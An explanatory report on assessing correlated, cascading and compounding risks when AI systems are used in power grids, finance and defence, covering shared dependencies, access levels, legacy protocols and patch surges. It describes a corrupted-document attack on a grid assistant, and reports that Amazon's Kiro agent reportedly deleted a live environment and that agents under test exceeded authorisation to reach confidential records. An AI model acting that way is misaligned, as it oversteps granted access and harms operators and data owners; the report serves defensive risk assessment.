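# Assessing correlated and compounding risks from AI in critical infrastructure

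## What correlated and compounding risk is, and where AI comes in

Correlated risk is the risk that several things fail together because something connects them. Compounding risk is the risk that one failure makes another more likely or more harmful. Engineers who design nuclear plants and aircraft have worked on both for decades. More recently, power companies, banks and armed forces have started using AI systems in their operations, and many of those systems depend on the same few models, cloud providers and data sources.

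Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm safety, the economy or national security. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a research review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, lists energy, water, transport, communications, health care and financial services as representative sectors. The list omits armed forces, though they plainly meet the definition.

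Much of the physical work in these sectors relies on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The fullest official advice on using AI in OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It sorts AI uses by layer, from the sensors on the machinery up to the business network. Near the machinery, most AI consists of small predictive models that do things like flag an odd reading or estimate when a generator will need repair. Large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) are typically used on the business side, sometimes with data exported from OT.

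CISA and its co-authors write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). But this guidance is voluntary, and keeping LLMs on the business network does not fully isolate OT from them. An LLM's recommendation there can still change what an engineer does in the control room. Some vendors also now ship OT devices with built-in AI, and these devices may need an internet connection to work.

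An AI operator is an AI system that prepares or makes operating decisions in an infrastructure system. People who do that work are called engineers or human operators, and the firm that owns the high-voltage lines is called a transmission company. A base model is a general AI model on which many separate products run. Privileged access means rights that ordinary users lack, such as changing settings, running commands or moving money. A barrier is a check or safeguard that should stop an error before it does harm.

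Human approval is the barrier people turn to first, but it can be much weaker than it looks. Approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and some means of changing the outcome. This test comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint mostly about much larger catastrophes.

### Common cause, cascade and compounding

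Correlation means only that failures are observed to cluster. At least three different things can explain why several systems fail on the same day, and people often use the terms for them interchangeably.

In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of one shared cause. For example, a faulty model update could disable the AI assistants of ten power companies on the same morning.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a power line trips, its load shifts to a neighbouring line, and that line overloads and trips too.

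Risks compound when one problem makes another more likely or more harmful, so that together they do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, if a storm brings down a power line while an unrelated fault has knocked out the phone network, repair crews cannot coordinate and a short outage becomes a long one. The older engineering literature calls this "escalating failure", in which a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an independent disruption in another.

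Official definitions of a cascade differ. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*, a glossary entry on infrastructure protection, reproduces a German definition and one from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The German definition requires a chain of events that goes back to a single origin, with each event causing the next. NERC's adds that the loss must be uncontrolled and must spread beyond an area identified by earlier studies. A blackout that stays inside that area would therefore meet the German definition but might not meet NERC's. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* emphasizes that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures increasingly likely. On this account, a cascade includes some compounding, so the categories overlap in practice.

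The two kinds of failure still need to be told apart because they have different remedies. Suppose two companies lose their AI assistants at the same time. The first failure may have caused the second, or both companies may have installed the same bad update. Sienicki and Sienicki note that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. The test is whether the second system would have failed if the first had kept working. If it would have, cutting the link between the companies would not help, and at least one of them needs a different supplier. If it would not have, a different supplier may not help much, and the link is the place to intervene.

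Infrastructures also depend on one another, which makes these risks harder to trace. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) cites two events from well before LLMs, the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's prolonged power crisis, as evidence that problems in one infrastructure affect others, directly and indirectly.

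Systemic risk is a related term from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply it to groups of AI systems that act on one another, with a blackout in an AI-run smart grid as one example. They focus on harm that emerges from the interaction, where each AI system may do its own job acceptably while the group produces a result that nobody could have deduced by examining each system separately. Such harm is hard to assess with any method that starts from a list of broken parts, because no part need be broken.

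### What sharing, access and weak foundations do to each other

Three features of AI in infrastructure matter most here, and they matter mainly in combination.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other domains, so a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. Buying from a different developer only partly removes this risk, because separately built models seem to process information in similar ways and may have the same weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a related problem with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents with similar base models and overlapping training data may converge on the same strategy, even if the firms that run them have no contact with each other. Unlike in an outage, the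 systems all keep running, but they act in the same way.

These risks can arise without anyone being careless. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when firms depend on the same external models, each firm's choice is reasonable on its own, but together the firms end up with something like a monoculture. It adds that no single firm can see the shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls.

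The general argument probably applies less directly to a grid control room. If most of the AI near the machinery still consists of small predictive models, as CISA's survey of uses indicates, a fault in a well-known LLM would not affect them. But those small models can share a vendor, a cloud service or a weather feed, so an assessment has to look at the whole supply chain. Thapa and colleagues include data sources, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels in that chain, and they warn that a compromise anywhere in it can expose otherwise unconnected organisations.

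If an AI assistant gets a switching sequence wrong, it only produces incorrect text when it has no access to the controls, but it opens the wrong breaker when it has the right to issue commands. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before human operators notice them. The same guidance lists a higher risk of cascading failure among the possible effects of unreliable AI in operational technology (OT), and attributes it to tighter coupling of actions. Tighter coupling leaves less slack between steps, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

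Insecure foundations let the action spread and slow the recovery. These are older hardware, software or protocols with weaknesses that everything built on them inherits. For example, a controller might carry out any well-formed command it receives because its protocol doesn't check the sender. Replacing such equipment is slow. Thapa and colleagues note that these systems run continuously and leave only short windows for testing. When something goes wrong, engineers have to restore service on the same old equipment, often with incomplete information about its state.

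The risk is much lower if any one of the three is missing. When companies share a model that has no access, its bad advice reaches many of them at once, but people still have a chance to reject it. If a model has access but only one company uses it, the harm is limited to that company. An old network with neither a shared model nor AI access has the same problems it had before AI.

### The grid assistant and the corrupted document

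Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario that shows the combination. A transmission company installs a vendor's AI assistant to help sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. Before answering, the assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, or a model update, before it reaches the company.

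Then, on a stressful day for the grid, the assistant draws on the corrupted material and recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The engineer on duty is short of time, has seen too many alerts, and accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The action might change protection settings (the thresholds at which equipment disconnects itself) or the assumptions behind power dispatch, and so put more stress on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other tools in the company reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates the repair.

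A security analyst could label parts of this "data poisoning", "prompt injection" (text that hijacks an AI system's instructions) or "supply-chain compromise". The labels would be accurate. They would not explain how one bad document comes to strain a neighbour's network. For that, Thapa and colleagues use five "risk dynamics":

- Capability emergence: AI helps the attacker to tailor the manipulation to its target.
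- Infiltration pathways: the corruption enters through a document source or an update, before the assistant has answered anything.
- Cross-system propagation: the error travels through shared data, dependent tools and the links between office computers and OT.
- Control authority: the engineer is formally in charge but, under time pressure and with an opaque recommendation, has little effective control.
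- Response capacity: diagnosis is slow, and it is unclear whether the vendor or the company should act.

These are aspects of one event and need not occur in that order.

The assistant in this scenario has no privileged access of its own, but it can affect the system because an engineer who does have access believes it. A check of the software's permissions alone would therefore have found nothing wrong. An honest mistake in a vendor's manual would set off much the same sequence without an attacker. The review covers safety failures only where they bear on security, so it gives such accidents less attention than an assessor should. The scenario involves a single company, but if the vendor supplied the same advisory to five transmission companies, there would be a common-cause failure as well as a cascade.

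Little of this has been observed, as Thapa and colleagues acknowledge. They sorted the 226 sources that passed screening by which of five dynamics each addressed, counting some sources more than once. Capability emergence had 157 sources. Cross-system propagation had the fewest, 23, which they attribute to the difficulty of observing and validating cascades that run through AI across sectors. The counts measure what researchers have written about, so they cannot show whether such cascades are rare or common. But the grid scenario is a constructed illustration, and they describe the claim that AI adds new routes for failures to spread as plausible. They support that claim by contrasting AI-speed failures with physical ones that take hours and leave time to respond. That contrast looks too strong, because a purely electrical cascade can finish in minutes.

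### What the usual assessment does

A conventional risk assessment lists the components, estimates how often each one fails, and multiplies those probabilities to find the chance that a component and all its backups fail at once. In a hypothetical example, a transmission company's AI assistant makes an unsafe recommendation once in 100 cases. A second AI system reviews the recommendations and misses one unsafe case in 10, and the engineer on duty also misses one in 10. The company multiplies these rates and estimates that an unsafe action gets through once in 10,000 cases.

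Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only under the independence assumption, which is that one barrier's failure does not change the odds of the next one failing. A shared cause changes those odds. If the reviewing system runs on the assistant's base model and consults the same corrupted manual, it may approve the recommendations it was meant to stop. In the worst case it misses all of them, and the figure rises to one in 1,000.

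Thorough probabilistic risk assessments, of the kind that nuclear regulators expect, do include a separate analysis of common causes. But the analyst has to know what the systems share, and customers of AI products often don't. Some early tools for making inventories of AI components exist, but Thapa and colleagues judge them too immature to let companies list all their dependencies.

The assessor therefore begins by identifying what the AI systems share and what each is allowed to do, since nobody can estimate a dependence they haven't noticed. The assessor then examines the older systems underneath, which determine how far a bad command can travel. Combining the probabilities makes sense only after these two steps, and the result depends heavily on how often the models fail together, which the assessor has to measure. The assessor can then trace how a failure would pass from one system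 to the next, first in general and then in a power grid, a financial market and a military organisation, which differ greatly in speed and in the consequences of a mistake. The last steps are a stress test, which is a study or exercise that puts the system under a severe but plausible shock, and a decision about what to change.

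## Listing what AI systems share and what they are allowed to do

The assessor first lists every AI system in the company, along with what each one depends on and what it can change. This information goes into a table with one column per system, so a shared dependency appears as the same entry repeated across a row.

Purchasing records miss AI features that a vendor has added to a product the company already owned, as well as engineers' use of public chatbots, such as pasting in an alarm log. Thapa and colleagues call such unapproved or undocumented use "shadow AI", and their examples include troubleshooting, incident analysis and writing code. Network logs will show some of it, because the traffic goes to known AI services. The company will only learn about much of the rest by talking to the people on shift, who will probably be more open if they don't expect to be disciplined.

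The barriers belong in the table too, including the human reviewers, since any of them may share a dependency with the system it checks.

### What each system depends on

For each system, the assessor fills in nine layers:

- Base model: the exact model and version. Two products with different brand names can run on the same one.
- Provider: the company that serves the model, which is often a cloud company and not the developer. The assessor also notes the account, since a suspended account stops every product that uses it.
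- Cloud region: the group of data centres where the software runs.
- Retrieval data: the documents and databases that the system looks up before it answers, such as manuals, incident tickets and the record of which lines are connected.
- Software libraries: ready-made code that the product includes, much of it free and written by outsiders.
- Update channel: the route by which new versions arrive, who can send them, and whether the company can delay them.
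- Identity service: the login system that confirms who a person or program is. Engineers may need the same login to switch the AI system off.
- Security tools: antivirus and monitoring software, which usually has deep rights over the machine it protects.
- Power: the electricity supply of the data centre and of the control room. A transmission company can have a loop here, if the data centre that runs its grid tools draws its power from the same grid.

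Electrical power is a shared dependency, though it is easy to leave off the list because it seems obvious. When the Iberian Peninsula lost power in April 2025, EU financial firms filed a significant number of incident reports, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026), a legal summary of the supervisors' figures.

The company can fill in some of these layers itself, but for most of them it needs information from its suppliers, who need it from their own suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how knowledge is split along this chain. The developer knows the model's limits but not how customers will use it. The firm that adapts the model for a particular job is often smaller and less technically capable. The final user knows the job best but may never hear about a fault that a supplier has already found. Suppliers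 sometimes withhold information for commercial reasons, and sometimes they don't know they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when two suppliers' products run together, so no supplier could have reported them in advance.

The assessor asks each supplier which model the product calls, where it runs, and what happens when that model is unavailable. The last question matters because a supplier's advertised backup model may run in the same cloud region as the main one. If a supplier won't answer, the assessor can enter "unknown". It seems safer to treat two unknowns in the same row as shared until someone shows that they differ, since assuming they differ would reward suppliers for not answering.

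### Two outages that exposed shared layers

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers in airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Business Standard cites the US Congressional Research Service, which put this at less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. The damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that others rely on.

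CrowdStrike later traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its product. A new set of detection rules referred to 21 input values, while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

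Some customers had stayed one version behind to avoid this kind of accident. This didn't help because the setting applied only to the program, while the detection rules went to everyone at once. An inventory that recorded only "security tool, one version behind" would have made these customers look protected. The update layer therefore needs a separate entry for each kind of update a product receives.

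The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 19 and 20 October 2025 had a different cause. It began in one region, northern Virginia, with the software that maintains the internet address of a database service called DynamoDB. By Amazon's account, two copies of that software fell out of sync. One overwrote a newer plan with an old one, and the other deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up. This left the database with no address, so programs that needed it could not find it.

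Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen. Other AWS services that depended on the database, including the one that starts new virtual servers, had fallen into a disordered state that engineers had to clear step by step. Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and several British banks were among those affected. Some customers outside Virginia also had problems, because a few of AWS's worldwide functions, such as changes to user permissions, ran through that region. A company with all its software in Frankfurt would have correctly listed "Frankfurt" as the location in its inventory, but that entry would not have shown that the software also depended on Virginia.

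Although neither company blamed an AI model, the outages are good evidence about the risk because AI products use the same clouds, login systems and security tools as other software.

### Deciding which dependencies matter

A complete table for a large company could have hundreds of entries, and most of them won't matter much. The most developed method for sorting them comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national financial authorities coordinate their work. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) sets out three tests for an AI service that a financial firm buys from outside.

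A service is critical to a firm if its failure or disruption could significantly impair the firm's viability, its critical operations, or its ability to meet key legal duties. The same product can be critical to one firm but not another, and it can become critical as a firm relies on it more. The FSB suggests counting critical AI applications from outside providers and checking whether they appear in banks' existing maps of what their critical operations need.

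Concentration is the extent to which firms across the sector rely on one provider or a handful. The FSB's indicators of it include market shares for models, hardware, cloud and data, and the number of critical AI services that depend on a single provider or on "closely connected" ones. Connections between providers matter because the large cloud companies increasingly sell chips, computing and models together. A bank that buys a model from one firm and computing from another may be buying both from the same group.

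Substitutability is how easily a firm could use something else. The indicators are the cost of switching, the time it takes, the number of competitive alternatives, and how well they perform. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, scores better than a model available only through its developer's cloud.

The FSB notes that none of these is necessarily a systemic risk by itself. The danger comes from a service that many firms use for something essential and can't replace quickly. The FSB also warns that having too many providers makes a firm's systems complex and hard to manage, so spreading the work over more suppliers isn't always a solution.

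The tests can be applied to a power company with small changes. A grid regulator could measure the share of national electricity demand served by companies that depend on a provider, whereas the FSB would measure the share of financial assets held by dependent firms.

The tests work best for a service that stops, but an AI service can also keep running and give wrong answers, and the two failures can get very different scores. If an assistant that drafts switching orders stops, the outage is a nuisance because engineers can write the orders themselves, as they did before. If it produces unsafe orders, the harm could be severe, and a ready substitute doesn't help until someone notices the problem. An assessor should therefore apply the criticality test twice, once for an outage and once for plausible but wrong output.

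For evidence of how concentrated AI supply is, the FSB report draws on surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which it describes as among the richest public sources. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of AI uses implemented by third parties rose from 17 to 33 per cent. The three most-named model providers accounted for 44 per cent of all model providers named, up from 18 per cent. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of third-party uses as highly material.

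That last figure is somewhat reassuring, but the firms assessed themselves, and the field has changed quickly in the two years since the survey. The FSB also asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses. Few authorities assess how critical AI services are, and there was little evidence that any examine substitutability in depth.

### What the official registers show

Supervisors can see concentration across a whole sector if every firm has to submit its table. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes this possible for finance. Under DORA, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT).

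The EU's three financial supervisors pooled these registers to find the providers the sector depends on most. ESMA, the one of the three that supervises securities markets, describes the steps in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The supervisors assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Providers that looked critical could object before the final decision.

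The supervisors designated 19 firms in November 2025. PwC Legal names cloud providers among them, as well as the telecoms companies Colt and Deutsche Telekom, the consultancy Accenture and the data-centre company Equinix. A bank that buys an AI product might never deal with the data-centre company whose building the product runs in.

No company that only makes AI is on the list. Reuters, in *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, reported on 2 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were still not on it. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expected AI companies to meet the criteria in future but gave no date. Their absence could mean that banks don't yet use these models for much that is critical, which would fit the FSB's finding that use appears limited. Or banks may reach the models through a cloud provider, in which case the contract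 in the register is with the cloud company. The list alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Britain has a similar regime, under which the Treasury designates "critical third parties". The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported the next five on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. At least four companies (AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg) are on both the British and the EU lists, so a failure at any of them could disrupt both financial systems at once.

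British oversight covers only specific services, not each provider's whole business, and financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The data on suppliers should also improve. From 2027, firms will have to report more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to the law firm Linklaters in *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

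These registers record contracts, but the FSB points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract. If a team downloads an open-weight model and builds a tool on it, the company then depends on a model that may not appear in any register.

EU financial firms reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and about 29 per cent originated with third-party providers, according to Mondaq. About a third of all incidents crossed a border. Two-thirds caused little or no disruption. Supplier failures are common but serious ones are a minority, which is a good reason to spend most of the effort on services that pass the criticality test.

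Power companies and armed forces are outside both regimes, but they can use the same contract terms. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) lists the terms EU financial firms must already require from ICT suppliers, including incident notification, audit rights, and conditions on subcontracting. On 31 July 2026 the EU supervisors added a statement on the risks from the most advanced AI models, in which they told the developers' customers to look more closely at subcontractors, among other things. The statement puts no new legal duties on the developers. A transmission company that wants to know who its suppliers' suppliers are could ask for the same terms, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get them.

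### What each system can change

For the second question, what a system can change, four levels of access are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the AI operator can do | Last chance to stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Read | View data and produce reports or alerts | When somebody uses the result |
| Advise | Recommend a specific action, which a person then carries out | While that person prepares the action |
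| Act after approval | Carry out an action once a person has approved it | At the moment of approval |
| Act alone | Carry out an action without asking | After the action, if there is still time |

The level applies to a task, not a product. An assistant that advises on switching, files maintenance tickets by itself, and has no access to protection settings needs three entries.

A system's official level of autonomy can also differ from its real one, since human approval can become a formality. Suppose an engineer has approved 400 orders in a row, typically after six seconds each. The system is officially at "act after approval", but it would be prudent to assess it as acting alone.

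Whether people can correct a mistake after it has happened depends on a comparison of times. The time to harm runs from the wrong action to serious damage. The time to intervene is everything people need in order to stop it. Correction works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < time to harm.

Take an AI system that sets the charging plan for a large battery a day ahead. If someone needs an hour to spot a bad plan and ten minutes to replace it, there is plenty of time, and the system could reasonably act alone. If a system opens a breaker and overloads a line that disconnects within a minute, an engineer who needs five minutes has no chance. The protection then has to come before the action, from an approval or from a fixed limit that the AI system can't override. (All these times are illustrative.)

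If an order must go out within two minutes and a careful review takes ten, the engineer who has to approve it will either do so without a careful review or let the deadline pass. Before relying on human approval, the company should measure how long a careful review takes on a busy day.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends that companies push the data an AI system needs out of operational technology (OT) without giving the system a standing connection into it. The system can then read the data and give advice but can't act on the equipment, whatever its instructions or mistakes. The guidance also recommends keeping people involved in decisions and planning for critical operations to continue if the AI system fails. Some uses, such as balancing supply and demand within seconds, still need a connection back to the equipment.

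For those uses, Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which the AI system has narrow permissions and reaches its tools through an intermediary that can refuse its requests. The system is isolated from other systems it doesn't need, its actions can be rolled back, and a human approves the consequential ones. In a power grid, rollback can restore an old software setting but can't undo a blackout.

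### When the real access is wider than the intended access

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change it. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete the environment it was working in and rebuild it.

Amazon disputed this explanation and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon stressed that the incident affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one region in China. The company has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live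 systems.

Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the same environment, though an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it. Both accounts lead to the same correction to the inventory. The agent had an engineer's permissions, which were too broad, and an assessor who relied on the product's default setting would have recorded "act after approval" for a system that could act alone.

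The access entry should record what the system's credentials technically permit, not just its intended job. This is particularly important for agents, because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which may include calling other AI systems and outside tools. An agent's effective access includes everything it can reach through them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites work on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions. An entry that was accurate at installation may therefore need checking again months later.

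India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, described incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation during research and evaluation and reached business records containing personal and confidential information, Business Standard reported. The organisations that held the records had not noticed, and learned of the access only because the AI providers disclosed it. The agents were being tested and were not running infrastructure, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would do the same. They are still relevant to the comparison of times, because an organisation can't intervene if it never notices the action.

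### The example: a transmission company and its three barriers

The rest of the assessment follows an invented transmission company, with illustrative details and numbers. An AI assistant proposes switching orders, which are instructions to connect or disconnect lines by closing or opening breakers. Each order must pass three barriers. First, a second AI model, from a different developer, reviews the assistant's reasoning. Next, a rule-based power-flow check calculates how much each line would carry after the switch and blocks the order if any line would exceed its limit. Finally, a human approver in the control room accepts or rejects the order, and the software carries it out if she accepts.

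The inventory looks like this:

| | Assistant | Second AI model | Power-flow check | Human approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Acts after approval | Advises the approver | Can block an order | Can send or reject an order |
| Base model | Model A | Model B | None | None |
| Provider | Developer A | Developer B | None | None |
| Cloud region | Cloud X, region 1 | Cloud X, region 1 | Company server | Company workstation |
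| Retrieval data: documents | Manuals, incident tickets | Manuals | None | Assistant's summary |
| Retrieval data: grid topology | Topology database | Topology database | Topology database | Topology database, shown on screen |
| Software libraries | Agent toolkit T | Agent toolkit T | Specialist vendor's solver | Display software |
| Update channel | Automatic, from developer A | Automatic, from developer B | Company, after testing | Company, after testing |
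| Identity service | Company login | Company login | Company login | Company login |
| Security tools | Cloud X's own | Cloud X's own | Tool S | Tool S |
| Power | Data centre | Data centre | Control centre | Control centre |

The company was right to buy its two AI models from different developers, to keep the power-flow check on its own server, and to have its staff test updates to the check before installing them. Someone who looked only at the base models would conclude that the barriers are independent.

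Two rows have the same entry in all four columns. One is the login service. If it fails, nobody can propose, check or approve an order through this system, and the control room notices immediately. Engineers go back to giving orders by telephone, which is slow, and the delay could be serious in an emergency, but the failure doesn't cause any unsafe order to go out.

The other is the topology database, the record of which lines and breakers are connected. Control-room staff update it by hand after repairs. If an entry is wrong, everything keeps running, and all three barriers may approve the same unsafe order.

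Suppose three identical lines, A, B and C, run side by side between two substations. Each can carry up to 500 megawatts (MW), and the lines in service share a total load of 900 MW equally. Line C is out for repair, but nobody has recorded this, so the database still shows it as connected. The assistant proposes to disconnect line B for maintenance.

The second AI model rates the order as reasonable because its data show that two lines would remain. The power-flow check divides 900 MW between lines A and C, gets 450 MW each, and passes the order because that is below the 500 MW limit. The approver's screen shows line C in service, so she accepts the order. In reality, line A is now the only line in service and must carry all 900 MW, or 180 per cent of its limit. It disconnects within a minute, before anyone can work out what has happened.

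Each barrier worked correctly given the information it had. Better AI models would not have helped, nor would a third reviewer relying on the same topology database. The barriers needed a source of information that doesn't pass through that database. Meters on the lines would have shown no flow through C and 450 MW on each of A and B, instead of the 300 MW the database implied. Real control rooms usually have such measurements, along with software that compares them with the recorded topology. None of this company's three barriers uses them, and connecting the power-flow check to the meters would probably be the cheapest way to make that check independent.

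## Checking the older systems underneath, and the outages of November 2026

After the inventory, the assessor checks the older equipment underneath the AI systems for weaknesses. The assessor also examines how people repair it, because repairs can themselves cause outages.

### What makes a foundation insecure

Some control protocols, including Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common in industry, don't check who sent a command. A Modbus message contains a device's address, a code for the action and sometimes a value, but nothing that proves where it came from. That was reasonable when the only machines on the line were in the same building. Today someone who gets into a control network, as attackers did at Polish energy sites in December 2025, may be able to send commands that the equipment treats as genuine. Newer versions of some protocols do check the sender, but older devices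 often can't run them.

Suppose the transmission company's breakers use a protocol like this. The assistant's commands still have to pass the three barriers, but commands from an infected maintenance laptop, or from any other AI tool connected to the same network, go straight to the breakers. The assessor therefore needs a list of every machine that can reach the breakers.

Equipment becomes more dangerous when its manufacturer stops fixing it. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes a supermarket refrigeration controller in which VulnCheck, a US security firm, published 14 flaws. One of them lets an attacker take complete control without a password. The manufacturer had issued no fixes since March. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit the flaws 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a US government database. Owners can only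 keep such a device off the internet and plan to replace it.

Large public systems have the same problem. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, assessed 138 systems at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. It rated 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, according to *The FAA has had equipment issues for decades, causing real-world problems* (Skores, 2025). Of those 105 systems, 58 are critical to the safety and efficiency of US airspace.

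A flaw in widely reused code affects products that seem unrelated. Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021, was in a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. YesWeHack's *CVE surge* lists it among the flaws that have each affected hundreds or thousands of applications or organisations. A company could buy two products from competing vendors and find the same flaw in both, which is why the inventory has a row for software libraries.

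A backup can share a flaw with the system it is supposed to replace. In September 2025 an outage stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. CBS News reported in *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* that an American Airlines executive said two cut fibre-optic cables had taken out both the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA said its contractor, L3Harris, had failed to make sure the redundant parts worked.

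Earlier that year, controllers handling flights to Newark twice lost radar and radio briefly when a data line failed and its backup didn't work. When the line failed a third time, the backup took over, which ABC News' *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online* attributes to a software update the FAA had installed two days before. An inventory that lists a backup should therefore say when somebody last switched over to it and whether it worked.

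### When everyone repairs at once

Known weaknesses can be fixed, but their number has grown very quickly. People often cite Microsoft's monthly security release, which fixed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times the 63 it fixed in November 2025.

The two figures cover slightly different sets of flaws. The 1,235 includes 142 flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, according to ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026). The 63 excludes fixes to Chromium, the Google-led code that Edge is built on, according to Security Garden's *Microsoft November 2025 security updates* (2025). Without the browser flaws, the 2026 figure is 1,093, the number given in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which is about 17 times the 2025 figure.

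November 2025 was also an unusually light month. Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws in October 2026, against 172 in October 2025, or about eight times as many. ITHome's monthly figures for January to November add up to about 5,400, against 1,111 a year earlier. (ITHome prints a total of 5,155, which doesn't match its monthly figures.) Overall, Microsoft fixed nearly five times as many flaws in 2026 as in the same months of 2025, with almost all of the increase since the summer.

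The number of new flaws recorded across all software vendors has roughly doubled since 2025. VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 a day later and 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). In February the main forecasting group for such counts had put the most likely 2026 total at about 59,000, with a range that went as high as 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Some of the rise comes from organisations adding old flaws to their catalogues, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

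AI probably accounts for most of the rest, though this is an expert judgement, not a count. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-driven research accounts for most of what his firm is seeing. Yet VulnCheck could trace only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The true number may be much higher, since people who report a flaw often don't say how they found it. Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that advanced AI models were finding more problems in code it had already studied closely, and that it expected larger releases to become normal.

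Attackers use very few of these flaws, about 1.4 per cent according to VulnCheck, and the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack had grown by only 217 entries by mid-November. But companies can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose, so they can't safely leave most of them for later. They also have less time to act. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

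A fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals what was wrong with it. Delaying a fix is therefore risky. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found hackers are getting better at using AI to make these comparisons. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using AI agents to automate intrusions at machine speed. *'It's not fine'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the campaigns had run since at least August and had targeted finance, energy, defence and health care, among other sectors.

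Many organisations now install many fixes in the same few days, so the fixes themselves can become a shared cause of failure. The simplest case is a faulty fix that breaks the same product everywhere, as CrowdStrike's did. A sound fix can also cause trouble if the restart it requires exposes an old fault that did no harm while the machine kept running. Staff with several times as many fixes to install also have less time to test each one. A column in Observer describes technology teams that face this work on top of new AI projects and system replacements they had already promised, with nobody deciding which comes first. The columnist works with such teams but claims no inside knowledge of any particular outage.

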